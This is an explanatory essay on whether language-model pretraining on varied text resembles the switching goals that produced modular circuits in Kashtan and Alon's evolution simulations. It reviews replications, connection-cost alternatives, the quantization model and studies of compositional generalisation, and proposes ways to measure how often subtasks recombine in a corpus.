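# Whether next-token pretraining on diverse text acts as a modularly varying environment

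## How switching goals produced modular circuits in simulated evolution

A system is modular when its parts have strong internal interactions but interact only weakly with one another. Living things are modular at several scales. Organs do separate jobs, and John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019) gives the example of protein subunits that keep working after a biologist fuses them to other proteins. Engineers make systems modular by planning, but natural selection involves no planning, and biologists still disagree about why it produces modular organisms. Computer simulations of evolution make this harder to explain, because the networks that evolve in them usually have connections between nearly all their parts.

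One proposed explanation for modularity in organisms is that the demands on them keep changing one part at a time. For example, the food supply may change while the climate stays the same. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, tested a version of this idea in simulation. They repeatedly switched selection between goals built from the same subgoals in different combinations, which they called modularly varying goals (MVG), and their networks became modular.

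A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous, varied collection of documents. A chemistry lecture and a Python script call for different combinations of skills, but some skills, such as arithmetic, are useful in both. Some researchers suspect that this variety pushes language models towards reusable internal parts, as switching goals did in the simulated networks. This depends on whether training on text meets the conditions that produced modularity in the simulations.

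### Next-token pretraining

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first of their four training stages; the later ones teach the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason through problems with checkable answers. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and learns the right answer after each mistake. In pretraining, a neural network makes the guesses, and after each one the training program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes.

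The loss measures how bad the guesses were. If the network gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$: zero for a confident correct prediction, and larger the less likely the network had rated the truth. Over $N$ tokens the training program takes the average,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and the bar means "given".

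*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes one such training run in enough detail for anyone to replay a step of it. The dataset contained 332 million documents, each a single web page, code file or paper, with an average length of 1,356 tokens. General web pages supplied 66.7% of the tokens, educational web pages 13.3%, code 12% and scientific and mathematical text 8%. The software chose a source at random for each document and took documents from that source in shuffled order. It joined them end to end with a separator token between them and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. For most of the run, each batch contained 1,152 windows.

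In each gradient step, the program computed the average loss on a batch and the gradient of that loss, which lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moved all the weights a small distance in a direction that should lower the loss. The run took 80,957 steps over 400 billion tokens, and no document was repeated. The loss on text held back from training fell to 2.58, which corresponds to the same average uncertainty as choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. A network that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8.

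The makeup of each batch matters most for the comparison with evolution. At the sizes Donaghy and colleagues give, one batch contained some 3,500 documents, including roughly 290 code files and 56 scientific or mathematical texts, so code and prose affected the same weights in the same step. The run lowered a mixture loss, which is one fixed loss averaged over many kinds of text, each weighted by its frequency. Some developers change the proportions during training. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, the developers started with a mixture of 19 datasets and adjusted it continuously over 12.5 trillion tokens.

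### Circuits under a changing goal

Kashtan and Alon used a genetic algorithm to evolve circuits of NAND gates. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate circuits. In each generation, it scores every circuit, makes more copies of the better ones and randomly changes the copies. A NAND gate takes two binary inputs and outputs 0 only if both are 1, and enough of these gates together can compute any logical function. The circuits could also include feedback connections, as Langdon notes in his online bibliography of genetic programming.

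Each circuit received four binary inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and had to compute one of two functions:

$$G_1 = (X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ AND } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

$$G_2 = (X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ OR } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

XOR yields 1 when its two inputs differ. The two XORs here are subtasks, meaning computations that more than one larger goal needs. The goals differ only in the operation that joins the two XORs.

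G1 and G2 have similar formulas, but their outputs differ on eight of the 16 possible input patterns. G1 is true on four patterns and G2 on twelve. A circuit that computes G1 perfectly therefore gets half its answers wrong when the goal switches to G2. No input indicated which goal was in force, so the circuit had to change its wiring by mutation. With such an input, one unchanging circuit could have served both goals.

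In one set of runs the goal was always G1, and in the other it switched between G1 and G2 every 20 generations. A perfect circuit evolved in 36 of the 50 fixed-goal runs and in all 50 switching runs. Late in the switching runs, the population needed only about five generations to recover after each switch.

To compare the wiring, Kashtan and Alon needed a number for structural modularity, that is, for dense connections within groups of units and sparse connections between them. They started from a measure that network scientists call $Q$. Divide the network's nodes into $K$ groups. Let $L$ be the total number of connections, $l_s$ the number that run inside group $s$, and $d_s$ the number of connection ends that the nodes of group $s$ have between them. Then

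$$Q=\sum_{s=1}^{K}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term in the bracket is the share of connections that stay inside the group. The second is the share expected by chance if each node kept its number of connections but connected to others at random. For example, two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, three inside each triangle. Each triangle has seven of the fourteen connection ends, so treating the triangles as separate groups gives $Q = 2 \times (3/7 - 1/4) \approx 0.36$. Putting all six nodes in one group gives $Q = 0$. An algorithm tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest $Q$.

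Raw $Q$ has a defect: small or sparse networks can score well by accident. Kashtan and Alon corrected for this by rescaling:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q_{\text{real}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}}-Q_{\text{rand}}}.$$

$Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of randomly rewired networks whose nodes keep the same numbers of connections, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible score for a network with those numbers of connections. A network with a $Q_m$ of 0 is no more modular than expected by chance, and one with a $Q_m$ of 1 is as modular as possible.

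Circuits that evolved under the fixed goal had an average $Q_m$ of 0.12, compared with 0.54 for circuits that evolved under switching goals. A human reader could also understand what the modules did. One group of gates computed X XOR Y, another computed Z XOR W, and a small final group combined the two results.

That layout suits a world that alternates between G1 and G2 because moving two wires can turn a perfect solution for one goal into a perfect solution for the other. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of the two XOR groups. Suppose one gate of the final group computes NAND($a$,$a$), another computes NAND($b$,$b$), and a third computes the NAND of those two results. The output is $a$ OR $b$. Swapping the second inputs of the first two gates makes both compute NAND($a$,$b$), so the output becomes $a$ AND $b$. The eight gates that compute the XORs (four per XOR, in the usual construction)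 stay as they are. In a tangled circuit, the same change of behaviour may need many simultaneous mutations, and most mutations that help one half of the computation will damage the other. Kashtan and Alon gave a similar explanation. They suggested that over many switches the population drifts to a region of the space of possible networks where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that region seems to be where the modular networks are.

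### What the controls rule out

The headline comparison alone would be compatible with several looser claims, and the controls in the 2005 paper dispose of three of them.

A problem with separable parts is not enough to yield a network with separable parts. In the fixed-goal runs, populations evolved toward G1 the whole time and had a modularity score of only 0.12, even though G1 splits cleanly into two XORs and an AND. This is the most awkward finding for language models, because the easiest argument that they contain modules starts from the observation that language has parts, and G1 has parts too.

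Kashtan and Alon also tried goals that varied at random, without a common set of subgoals, and no modularity emerged. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a survey, reports that random variation sped up evolution somewhat, but less than modular variation did. Shared subgoals are evidently important, since selection cannot favor keeping a solution to a subtask that never returns.

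When Kashtan and Alon took populations that had become modular and stopped switching the goal, while still selecting for small circuits, modularity decayed. The pressure for small circuits probably explains why, since using one gate for both XORs saves a gate and has no disadvantage while the goal stays fixed. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later obtained modular structure from switching goals in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

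Oddly, circuits evolved faster when the goal kept switching than when it stayed fixed. In a 2007 follow-up, Kashtan, Alon and Elad Noor found that modularly varying goals generally gave a large speed-up, while randomly varying goals helped only sometimes. They suggested that a switch can move a population off a local maximum, a design that no single small change improves even though much better designs exist. In the two logic goals, a circuit that always outputs 0 is an obvious trap of this kind. It is right on 12 of the 16 input patterns of G1, and many first steps towards a real solution would lower that score. Under G2 it is right on only four, so a lineage that has settled on it loses its advantage within one goal period. If the speed-up works this way, speed and modularity are partly separate effects of switching, and evidence for one in another system would not be evidence for the other.

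### The retina task and a failed replication

Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks, which are closer to language models than logic circuits are, though a genetic algorithm set their weights instead of gradient descent. Each network received a picture four pixels wide and two high, as a toy retina. Certain patterns in the left half counted as a left object, and slightly different patterns in the right half counted as a right object. One goal was to answer whether both objects were present (L AND R), and the other was to answer whether at least one was (L OR R). The subtasks were detecting the left object and detecting the right object. The networks averaged a $Q_m$ of 0.15 with a fixed goal and 0.35 with switching goals. Switching goals increased modularity, as it did in the circuits, but by about half as much.

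AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, took up these results largely through *Evolution of Modularity*, where Wentworth summarizes them as the rule that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". If the rule also holds for trained networks, someone who knows how the training environment divides into parts could predict which parts a model contains and look for them, including whatever part represents its goals.

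In 2022 a team mentored by Wentworth at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to build on this work. They first repeated the retina experiment but could not replicate its result. Their networks were equally non-modular under fixed and switching goals, and varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method did not change this.

The attempt differed from the original in two ways. The team left out the logic circuits because the neural networks were simpler to program, so it did not test the stronger of the two results. It also replaced Kashtan and Alon's procedure for choosing parents with a simpler one, reasoning that this detail should not affect modularity. Langdon records that the original procedure ran several populations side by side as "islands". Every ten generations, copies of the 50 best networks on each island went to all the others, where they replaced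 networks that selection had eliminated. This arrangement is unusual and could plausibly affect which solutions a population finds. Still, the team's reasoning was fair. If switching goals are a general cause of modularity, in cells and brains and perhaps in language models, the effect should survive a change in how a program picks parents.

By June 2022 the team was asking others to try the logic-circuit experiment, and Kashtan was still willing to hand out his original code.

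The team saw two possible explanations for the failure. Its version of the algorithm might have been unable to find modular solutions, or alternating between only two goals may favour networks that cope well with that one switch, whether or not they are modular. The goals lend the second explanation some support. The two XORs always occur together in G1 and G2, as the left and right detectors do in the retina task, and only the operation between them varies. A non-modular network, in which the subtasks share units, therefore needs only to adapt easily, by luck, to the change between AND and OR. The team proposed drawing from a very large set of goals, all made of the same subtasks, so that a network is never selected on the same goal twice and cannot specialise in any particular switch.

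### Modules without any switching

A more basic challenge to the MVG account had appeared nine years earlier. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, granted that switching goals can produce modules but doubted that this explains much of the modularity in nature. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence for the account, but nobody knew how many natural environments change in the required modular way, or change fast enough. Clune et al. proposed instead that, because connections take resources to build and maintain, selection for wiring that uses fewer resources might produce modules as a by-product.

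Clune and colleagues tested the effect of a connection cost on the same retina task, with the goal held fixed at L AND R. In one condition selection looked only at performance. In the other it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, defined as the summed squared length of all connections. The cost entered selection only a quarter of the time, so performance remained the stronger pressure. Each condition had 50 trials, and each trial ran for 25,000 generations with 1,000 networks. The paper reported plain $Q$ and not the rescaled $Q_m$, so its figures can be compared with each other but not directly with those from 2005. Median $Q$ was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network put the left-hand and right-hand inputs into separate modules in 56% of the trials with a cost and in none of the trials without one.

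The modular networks also performed better and adapted faster. The median trial produced a perfect network with a connection cost and a network that was 98% correct without one. Clune and colleagues then took perfect networks from both conditions and changed the goal once, to L OR R. The networks that had evolved under a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. When the goal changed in the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Kashtan and Alon's circuits had also adapted quickly, but they had evolved under switching goals, while these networks had evolved under a fixed goal until the test.

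To help explain the result, Clune and colleagues separately searched the space of possible networks for the best performance at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at nearly every combination, including many with high cost and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore does not push a population out of the non-modular region. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost, however, most were modular. When mutations simply removed connections ten times as often as they added them, the networks became neither sparser nor modular.

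Clune and colleagues also gave the networks a task that does not decompose. The networks had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from every input. A connection cost still raised modularity above the level of networks selected for performance alone, although not as far as on the decomposable task. So some structural modularity can arise from a connection cost, without modular goals or switching. Weight decay, a routine part of pretraining that keeps pulling weights towards zero, is loosely comparable to a connection cost. Donaghy and colleagues applied it to most of the weights in their run. The analogy is imperfect because weight decay shrinks connections and seldom deletes them. It is still close enough that dense clusters in a language model's wiring would not, by themselves, show that varied text had produced them.

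Clune and colleagues also tested switching goals. Switching between the two retina goals raised modularity in their simulations, at its strongest to about the level that a connection cost achieved under a fixed goal. Combining the two pressures raised it further. When the goal changed too slowly, the effect of switching weakened and the connection cost did significantly better. Their mutation scheme closely followed Kashtan and Alon's. A second group therefore obtained the MVG effect on the same task where the AI Safety Camp team found nothing, which makes it unlikely that the 2005 retina result was a fluke. But the effect seems to depend on settings that nobody has fully identified, including how often the goal changes. The clean results from the logic circuits therefore make it look like a firmer basis for predictions about a very different kind of system than it is.

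*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) also reports that, in a model of hosts and parasites, simulated gene networks whose targets alternated over time did not become more modular under any combination of parameters tested. The theory of modularly varying goals (MVG) would predict this for the main version of the model, where the whole target changed at each alternation and nothing carried over from one goal to the next. But modules also failed to evolve in a variant where only half of the genes took part in the contest.

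*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) reports that modules evolved in simulated gene networks without any change of goal over time. In its model, one genotype has to produce several partly overlapping patterns of gene activity under different conditions, as the cells of different tissues do with the same DNA. New patterns must arise while the old ones survive, and modules keep the two from interfering with each other. Under modularly varying goals (MVG), by contrast, the genes themselves must change after each change of goal. In this respect, pretraining looks more like Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's scenario than Kashtan and Alon's, because its targets are all present at once and a single set of weights has to predict code and prose within the same gradient step.

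## Finding goals and recurring subtasks in text

Anyone who compares pretraining with Kashtan and Alon's switching goals must first decide what in the text corresponds to a goal such as G1, a subtask such as XOR, and a switch between goals. Kashtan and Alon specified their goals before evolving any circuits, but web text has no predefined goals.

Something that helps a model predict one token may be useless for predicting the next. An example is the invented sentence "The two jars of jam cost £6, so each jar costs £3," if each word, number and symbol is one token.

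| Next token | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|
| jars | The noun after "two" is plural |
| jam | Knowledge of what people keep in jars |
| cost | The subject is "jars", so the verb is plural, although the nearest noun, "jam", is singular |
| 6 | Only a rough idea of jam prices, since nothing earlier settles the number |
| jar | The noun after "each" is singular, and is probably one that the sentence already contains |
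| costs | The subject is now "jar", so the verb is singular |
| £ (second time) | The earlier price was in pounds |
| 3 | The total was 6 and there were 2 jars, and 6 divided by 2 is 3 |

Number agreement helps with four of these predictions ("jars", "cost", "jar" and "costs") and division with only one. Both are also useful in many other places, since English sentences without sums still need agreement and spreadsheets need division but hardly any grammar. Subtasks are therefore fairly easy to find in text, at least informally, but goals are harder to find.

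A whole document lasts long enough to serve as a goal, but it contains too much. A contract runs for thousands of tokens, much as G1 applied for a whole goal period, and a separator token marks where it ends. But an average document takes well over a thousand predictions, which probably use most of the common subtasks of English. Two documents would then differ mainly in how often they use each subtask, whereas G1 and G2 differ in how the subtasks combine.

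A single prediction is the smallest candidate for a goal, and the only one that the training program scores. It also resembles G1, where two XORs jointly determine one output bit. Similarly, predicting the "3" in the jam sentence requires both finding the two numbers and dividing them. However, many predictions seem to need only one subtask, which leaves nothing to combine.

A sentence or paragraph is an intermediate unit. The jam sentence needs agreement, copying, price knowledge and division, while the next sentence might still involve jam and prices but need no arithmetic. Modularly varying goals (MVG) require this kind of change. However, someone has to decide where passages begin and end, and two subtasks in one passage may never contribute to the same prediction. Agreement yields "cost" and division yields "3", and a network could handle each without the other. Passages are therefore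 convenient for counting which subtasks occur together, but single predictions are better for judging whether those subtasks interact.

A switch is then the move from one passage to another. In the simulations, the goal switched at particular times, but a pretraining batch contains thousands of passages, so goals vary within each batch as well as between training steps. Whether that difference matters is a separate question from whether text contains the right goals.

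### When a change of goal is modular

The AI Safety Camp team noticed that the papers on MVG never defined modular change, and proposed a definition. The variation between two losses, $L_1$ and $L_2$, is modular if some network $N_1$ does well on $L_1$, some network $N_2$ does well on $L_2$, and the two networks have identical parameters except inside a single submodule. For simplicity, the team took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible loss.

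G1 and G2 meet this definition because the eight XOR gates can stay the same while the final group changes. The jam sentence and its natural partner, "One jar costs £3, so two jars cost £6," also meet it. A network needs to divide for the original and multiply for the partner, but the grammar and price knowledge could be the same for both. The team expected such variation to favour modular networks because it makes the search after a switch smaller. If the submodule holds a tenth of the parameters, the optimiser has a tenth as many dimensions to search. The definition requires only that a suitable pair of networks exists, not that training would find it.

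A commenter on the team's write-up found a more serious gap. Large networks often need only a fraction of their parameters, say 10%. Rewriting that 10% is then enough to turn a solution of $L_1$ into a solution of $L_2$, so every change of goal counts as modular. The commenter suggested discarding the irrelevant parameters before applying the definition, and a member of the team agreed that this looked promising, though "irrelevant" would still need to be defined. The objection matters more for language models than for 20-node networks, because language models have parameters to spare. For text, the definition works better as a comparison of how much of the machinery a network uses for one passage would have to change for another than as a yes-or-no test.

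The team proposed drawing every goal from a large set, so that no network can specialise in one switch between goals, and called this *randomly sampled* modularly varying goals. Goals can repeat if they do so too rarely for a network to adapt to them. The team had not run this experiment when it proposed it, and acknowledged that the optimiser might fail to converge.

Text is closer to the random version than to the two-goal switch. Suppose, for illustration, that text involves 1,000 subtasks and each passage needs five, which gives about 8.3 trillion possible sets. The 332 million documents in the dataset of Donaghy and colleagues contain about 450 billion tokens, or nine billion passages of 50 tokens. Even if every passage needed a different set, the passages would cover about 0.1% of the possible sets, so a network could not prepare for each one separately.

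Real passages are much less evenly spread than that. Cookie notices and the licence text at the top of code files recur in nearly identical form, and a network can memorise them whole without separating any subtasks. A corpus therefore resembles the proposal with many repeated goals mixed in.

### The corpus as a collection of tasks

The idea that ordinary text already contains many tasks became prominent with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its developers, Radford, Wu and colleagues, argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it would be very hard to keep building a separate dataset and objective for every task a system should learn. They instead trained GPT-2 to predict text from millions of web pages, then tested it on tasks for which it had received no specific training. Given a document and questions about it, the largest version scored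 55 on CoQA, a test of conversational reading comprehension. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's more than 127,000 training examples.

This is good evidence that a corpus contains enough of something like reading comprehension for a network to learn it, but it is not evidence about the network's internal parts. Reading comprehension is also a much larger task than an XOR, and a network could learn it without forming separate modules for its subtasks.

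Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made a much more specific proposal. They supposed that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. The frequencies follow a power law: the $k$-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions

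$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Assume also that each prediction depends on only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has loss $a$ on the predictions they cover and $b$ on the rest. Adding up the frequencies of the missing quanta gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

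where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies sum to one. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the part of the loss that a network can still remove shrinks as a power of the network's size. Researchers had already observed this smooth improvement in real models, and the proposal explains it as the sum of many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues first checked the mechanism on artificial data. Each input belonged to one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask fell abruptly at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly.

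They then measured the exponent on Pythia, EleutherAI's family of language models, and found $\alpha \approx 0.083$. That value implies a very long tail of rare skills. The thousandth quantum would help about one 1,800th as often as the first, and halving the removable loss would take roughly 4,000 times as many quanta.

To look for the quanta, Michaud and colleagues compared the gradients of the loss on single tokens. If a network predicts two tokens with the same internal mechanism, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and used a standard algorithm to cluster them by the angle between each pair of gradients. With 400 clusters, many of the groups made sense. One contained places where the model continued a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. Most clusters contained predictions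 of a single token, usually for a coherent reason.

If quanta follow the power law, cluster sizes should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory, but a wide range of other slopes would be too. They also found that loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of all at once. They think this suggests that most predictions draw on several quanta, though they acknowledged that the underlying learning may be smooth.

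According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The original derivation assumed that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. That holds for plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimisers that rescale each parameter's update. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts that loss falls with the same exponent in network size and training steps, but the paper does not present it as a full account. For some distributions of skills, both models wrongly predict no benefit from extra parameters.

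Michaud and colleagues also simplified by treating the quanta as independent, though they suspected that a hierarchy would be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work from the same year by Liu and others, in which language models mastered component tasks before the composite tasks built from them. A hierarchy would produce this order, but so would frequency alone, because a component occurs at least as often as any composite that contains it.

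None of these corrections undermines the claim that many skills recur throughout a corpus with very unequal frequencies, but that is only half of what MVG requires.

### Recurrence and recombination

A subtask recurs if many passages need it, and recombines if those passages need it together with different subtasks. The artificial data of Michaud and colleagues shows that subtasks can recur without recombining. All 500 subtasks recurred, some of them extremely often, but each input needed exactly one, so they were never combined. The basic quantization model likewise assigns each prediction to one quantum. The finding that most real predictions seem to need several quanta therefore fits the MVG hypothesis better than the basic model does.

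Subtasks can also recur only in fixed combinations. If a corpus contained division only on shop receipts, always with a pound sign and two decimal places, a network could learn "divide and format as a price" as one operation. Separating the two would not improve its predictions on this corpus, and the joint version might need fewer parameters. Similarly, the XORs for Kashtan and Alon's circuits always came as a pair. Adding a few thousand recipes that divide quantities of flour might lead the network to learn division separately, because a network that could only divide money would then make mistakes that raise its loss. Adding more receipts, even a million, would not have this effect.

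How much recombination is enough? Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, answered this exactly for one artificial family of tasks. They built a "teacher" that contains $M$ modules, each a set of weights $\Theta^{(m)}$ for the first layer of a small neural network. To create a task, the teacher mixes a few of the modules in proportions $z^{(m)}$:

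$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}.$$

A "student" of the same design is trained on inputs and outputs from many tasks and has to infer the modules and their proportions. The question is whether a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve new mixtures of those modules.

Suppose there are six modules, each task combines two of them, and training includes the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. The student will probably fail on a task that combines modules 1 and 6, even though it has trained on both. The order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary, and nothing in this training makes the student use the same order for modules 1 to 3 as for modules 4 to 6. When it adds the weights of module 1 to those of module 6, it may be adding weights that belong to different units. If training also includes the pair 3–4, that task links the two groups and the student can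 handle any mixture of the six.

The general result requires the training tasks to meet two conditions. *Compositional support* means that every module appears in at least one task. *Connected support* means that one can get from any group of tasks to any other through groups that share a module. Schug and colleagues proved that if both hold, and the student has the same dimensions as the teacher and fits its training tasks perfectly on unlimited data, it generalises to every mixture. The number of training tasks it needs grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

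The proof also requires the proportions to vary independently within each group of tasks. If modules 1 and 2 only ever appeared together in equal parts, the student would be trained only on their sum, and no amount of data would allow it to separate them. The same problem arises in the receipts when division always appears with a pound sign.

However, the theorem's conclusion is weaker than the MVG hypothesis requires. The student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation, so each student module may combine several teacher modules and the student will still solve every task. A network can therefore generalise perfectly to new combinations without having one part for each subtask. Component reuse, where the same internal part performs the same subtask in several tasks, would need separate evidence.

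In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues found that students of this type did well on unseen combinations when every module had appeared in training. Two common designs, ANIL and MAML, failed. ANIL shares one set of features across tasks and changes only the final layer, while MAML shares a starting point from which it adjusts the weights for each task. The students that had succeeded also failed when each training task used just one module, even though training covered every module. Each task in the 500-subtask data also uses just one module.

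Connectedness also mattered in a more lifelike setting, where an agent in a grid world learned to predict the value of its moves under different mixtures of preferences for coloured objects. The agent made larger errors on new mixtures when the preferences had appeared in separate clusters during training, even though the number of mixtures was comparable.

Two findings by Schug and colleagues make it harder to apply their results to language models. Students with somewhat more capacity than the teacher did better, but students trained on all-or-nothing mixtures became noticeably worse at recovering the modules when they had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units or twice its modules. Adjusting weight decay did not fix this. Students also did worse when a new task combined more modules than any training task had. Schug and colleagues could not guarantee that gradient descent would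 reach the modular solution even where it was optimal.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, report more encouraging results for ordinary networks. They trained fully connected networks with no built-in modules on tasks from the same kind of teacher. When the teacher had 16 modules and each task used three, the networks explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the outputs of held-out tasks, with all six methods of describing the task to the network. Given enough training tasks, larger networks did better, whereas Schug and colleagues had found that excess capacity hurt. The results may differ partly because these networks received a description of each task and did not have to adjust parameters to work it out.

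The conditions on the training tasks still held after the change of architecture. Performance on new combinations fell when a module was missing from the training tasks or when the modules were split into isolated clusters. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but having a few very rare ones did. The finding about common modules is reassuring because word and skill frequencies in text are so unequal.

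Redhardt and colleagues also found that when a network generalised, a linear readout of its hidden units could recover which modules the task contained. This shows that the network represents the parts of the task, but a readout cannot show whether it computes them in separate places.

The coarse structure of real text almost certainly satisfies connected support, since tutorials mix Python with English and financial reports mix arithmetic with grammar. Finer subtasks could still be isolated, and nobody can list them by inspecting the text. Redhardt and colleagues used synthetic data because the process that generates real data is mostly unknown. They leave open which real training distributions would support generalisation to new combinations.

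### How many different tasks a network needs

The theorem of Schug and colleagues gives the number of tasks a perfect student needs. In practice, a network can also fit a limited set of tasks by memorising them, and researchers have separately studied how many tasks it takes before the network stops memorising.

In a widely used test case, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example paired a list of eight numbers with their weighted sum plus noise. One hidden set of weights applied throughout a sequence and defined the task. The network had to infer the weights from the earlier examples and predict the next sum.

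The training data contained a fixed number of tasks, $M$, and the test used new ones. A network can either work out which of the $M$ training tasks best fits the examples, which is optimal for the training data, or apply ridge regression, a general formula that works for any weights.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more sequences made the network behave more like the memoriser, and above it, more like ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, the standard run included each task nearly 4,000 times, so the network had enough opportunities to memorise.

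The threshold grew only modestly with the difficulty of the problem, roughly doubling each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of weights in the problem from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making a small network wider or deeper raised it, which suggests that a network with more room to memorise needs more variety before it stops memorising.

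The figure of 32,768 should not be taken as a target for text. These regression tasks share an algorithm but have no distinct subtasks that combine in new ways, so the experiment measures the effect of variety but not of recombination. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks, let alone count them.

Newer experiments test networks on recombination. Redhardt and colleagues counted the training tasks a network needed before it explained more than 95% of the variation on new combinations. That number grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and transformers needed fewer than plain networks. In image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that networks were perfect on combinations from training, but their accuracy fell by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations of familiar concepts.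 Training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations did little to close the gap. Training on more combinations helped more.

The nearest thing to a test on a large language model comes from *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use software tools. *CompoWorld* fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,000 recorded attempts at tasks. In one version each task took place in a single software environment, and in the other each task combined several. Both versions used the same number of environments. The model trained on combined tasks did better in all four comparisons, scoring 33.33 against 12.83 on one benchmark, AutomationBench. Training on single-environment tasks sometimes left the model slightly worse than it was before fine-tuning.

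The recombination account predicts this, but the combined tasks were also more complex and more varied, so it is hard to tell how much recombination contributed. The training was also short and came after the model had finished pretraining, and pretraining may have already given the model the parts that the combined tasks drew on.

### Measuring recombination in a corpus

A reader with access to a corpus could check how much it recombines subtasks. They would need a list of subtasks, a way to detect each one, and a rule for dividing the corpus into passages. They would then record which subtasks each passage requires.

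Suppose two corpora each have 1,000 passages, of which 400 need division and 400 need price formatting. In the first corpus, these are the same 400 passages. In the second, 160 passages need both, the number expected by chance, while 240 need only division and 240 need only price formatting. Each subtask recurs equally often in both corpora, but only the second favors a network that keeps the subtasks separate.

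Beyond pairs, one can ask how many partners a subtask really has. Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of subtask $i$'s pairings that are with subtask $j$. Then

$$E_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_{ij}\ln q_{ij}\Big)$$

is the effective number of partners. It equals 1 if $i$ always occurs with the same partner and 4 if it occurs equally often with four. To check for connected support, link every two subtasks that share a passage and see whether the result is a single network or several islands. It is also worth reading the corpus in random order and recording how often a passage needs a combination that no earlier passage needed. For a two-goal switch this rate would drop to zero almost immediately, and for randomly sampled goals it would stay high.

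All these numbers depend on the analyst's list of subtasks. Someone who writes separate detectors for division and multiplication will find both in many combinations, but a trained network might use one mechanism for both, or a table of memorized answers. The counts would then describe how the analyst's labels recombine, which may differ from how the network's mechanisms do. The gradient method of Michaud and colleagues takes the list from a model instead, but its clusters depend on how many the analyst requests. It also puts each token in just one cluster, which hides the predictions where several subtasks interact. The method risks circularity too, since a list derived from a model's internal workings is poor evidence about why the model has those workings. Deriving the list from one model and testing it on another would be safer, and an analyst should in any case repeat the count with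 several lists.

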